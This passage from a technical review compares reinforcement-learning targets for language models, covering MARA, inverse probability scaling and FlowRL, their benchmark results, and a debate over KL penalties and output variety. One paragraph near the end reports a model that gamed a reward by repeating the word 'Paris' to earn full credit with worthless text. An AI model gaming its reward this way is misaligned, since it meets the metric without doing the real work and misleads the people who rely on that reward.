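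Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good responses become equally likely in the target. The developer picks one good response z that the base model finds likely. Every other good response y then gets the reward

r(z) + β·log( π0(z)/π0(y) ).

A good response y has weight π0(y)·exp(r(z)/β)·π0(z)/π0(y) in the target, which equals π0(z)·exp(r(z)/β) whatever y is. In the four-answer example at β = 1, D's reward rises from 3 to 4.10, and C and D become equally common. Poor responses keep their ordinary rewards, so the model stays near the base model where it has found no good responses. For text, this target is again uniform over correct answers, so it has the same problem with padded wordings described in the previous section.

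GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, with and without verifiable rewards, and on a model that designs molecules. They report that MARA increased variety without reducing quality, and that it worked with either direction of the penalty. This supports their claim that the target matters, but it doesn't show that the target caused the narrowing in ordinary training, because a bonus for rare answers also counteracts drift and the effects of unfinished refits.

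### Aiming at reward-proportional sampling outright

Sinha and colleagues drop the base model from the target and aim for p ∝ R. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes get from appearing more often. If each outcome has its own logit z_i, the training dynamics become

dz_i/dt = R_i − p_i·Σ R,

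which comes to rest only when p_i = R_i/Σ R. Sinha and colleagues prove that training converges to this point from any start, assuming exact probabilities.

In practice, they estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples and set a minimum value to prevent extreme weights. With 16 samples, an outcome with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups and gets no credit from them.

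The method must also recognize when two responses have the same outcome. If every response in a group counts as different, all the estimated probabilities are equal and the scaling has no effect on GRPO. The three tasks in HypoSpace, the main benchmark, make this easy because every problem has a finite list of valid answers, and a program can check how many of them the model finds. The table shows the share of valid answers that Gemma-3 4B found after training.

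| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These differences are large, but the 43.9% in the first row is the best score from the 15 combinations of group size and minimum probability that Sinha and colleagues tried on the causal task. With groups of four, the score was 17.6%, barely above GRPO. They describe a clear trade-off between bias and variance, but at one minimum probability the scores for groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 were 42.0%, 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%, which looks more like noise. The table also omits the untrained model, so we can't tell whether the method preserves variety or creates it.

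On a drug-design task, the method found 7,371 different molecules that scored above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. On a harder version that restricted the chemical reactions, it found 1,478, compared with 1. The experiments did not include plain GRPO, so some of this gain may come from changing the training algorithm.

Balancing probability across outcomes doesn't guarantee varied responses. In a small grid experiment, Sinha and colleagues rewarded two destinations equally, one with 35 routes to it and the other with 7. The agent trained with GRPO ended up going almost only to the first. With inverse probability scaling, the agent kept going to both but still settled on a few routes to each. A language model could similarly give every correct answer but explain each one the same way every time.

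FlowRL takes its loss from GFlowNets, the reward-proportional samplers that came from drug discovery. A small extra network estimates the normalizing total Z for each prompt, and training minimizes the squared error in an equation that would hold exactly at the target. Zhu and colleagues found that the original loss became unstable on responses of thousands of tokens, so they divided the log-probabilities by the response's length |y|. The error is then zero when

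log( π(y)/π0(y) ) = |y|·( 15·r(y) − log Z ),

where r is the reward standardized within its group. This correction multiplies the exponent by the number of tokens. Between two responses of 1,000 tokens, a reward difference of one standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of e^15,000. With a correctness reward, the ideal result is therefore close to a filtered base model, despite the stated aim of sampling in proportion to reward.

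FlowRL had higher average accuracy than PPO and GRPO over six math benchmarks. Qwen2.5-32B scored 48.4% with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 35.6%, 32.0% and 32.5%, respectively. The larger model's GRPO baseline looks weak, since its score on one benchmark fell from 27.0% before training to 19.0% after.

The evidence on variety is less consistent. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, gave FlowRL's solutions to contest problems nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's. But on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, going from one attempt to 16 raised FlowRL's score by 18.8 points and GRPO's by 19.6, so the extra attempts helped FlowRL no more than GRPO. In the HypoSpace comparison, FlowRL found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

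### What is the variety for?

The post based on Korbak and colleagues' paper argues that even if one response were the best, we wouldn't want a language model to produce only that one. On this view, the target distribution is what we want, and the KL penalty is part of its definition.

Several readers disagreed in the comments. One argued that a system should usually give the output it judges best, and that randomness helps mainly when it gets several attempts. Even then, the reader said, the reward could express the real aim, such as solving the problem when earlier attempts have failed. The reader saw no reason why staying close to web text would be a good way to get ten different answers, which anticipates the objection of GX-Chen and colleagues. The reader thought the penalty was useful because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

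Another commenter defended staying close to the base model because people may never be able to give reliable feedback on a goal like telling the truth. Optimizing hard for bad feedback is dangerous, the commenter argued, and staying close to existing text is safer. A reply defending the post said the disagreement came from what people want a language model to be. It said that choosing the one best action in each situation may be right for a model that makes decisions in the world, but closeness to human text could be valuable in itself for a store of knowledge that models how people write and reason.

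The post's example of collapse supports the argument about guarding against bad rewards better than it supports the argument for variety. A model that earned 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" learned to repeat the word as often as possible, although repetition earned nothing extra. The problem is that terrible text could earn full reward. A reward that also depended on the quality of the writing would have ruled out such text without requiring varied outputs.

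The two purposes call for different targets. A developer worried about a flawed reward should keep the trained model close to the base model, because the base model's ratios carry information that the reward lacks. The developer can loosen this constraint as the reward becomes more reliable. Someone who wants variety for its own sake has no reason to preserve those ratios, so a target like MARA's makes more sense.

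In Lean the reward is about as reliable as a reward can be, so the first purpose matters little. Variety does raise the chance of finding a proof, because trained models still fail often and a second attempt helps little if it repeats the first one's mistake. A model that matched the filtered target exactly would always succeed on its first attempt, so variety would not raise its chance of finding a proof, but a mathematician who wanted to compare several proofs of a theorem would still want variety from it.
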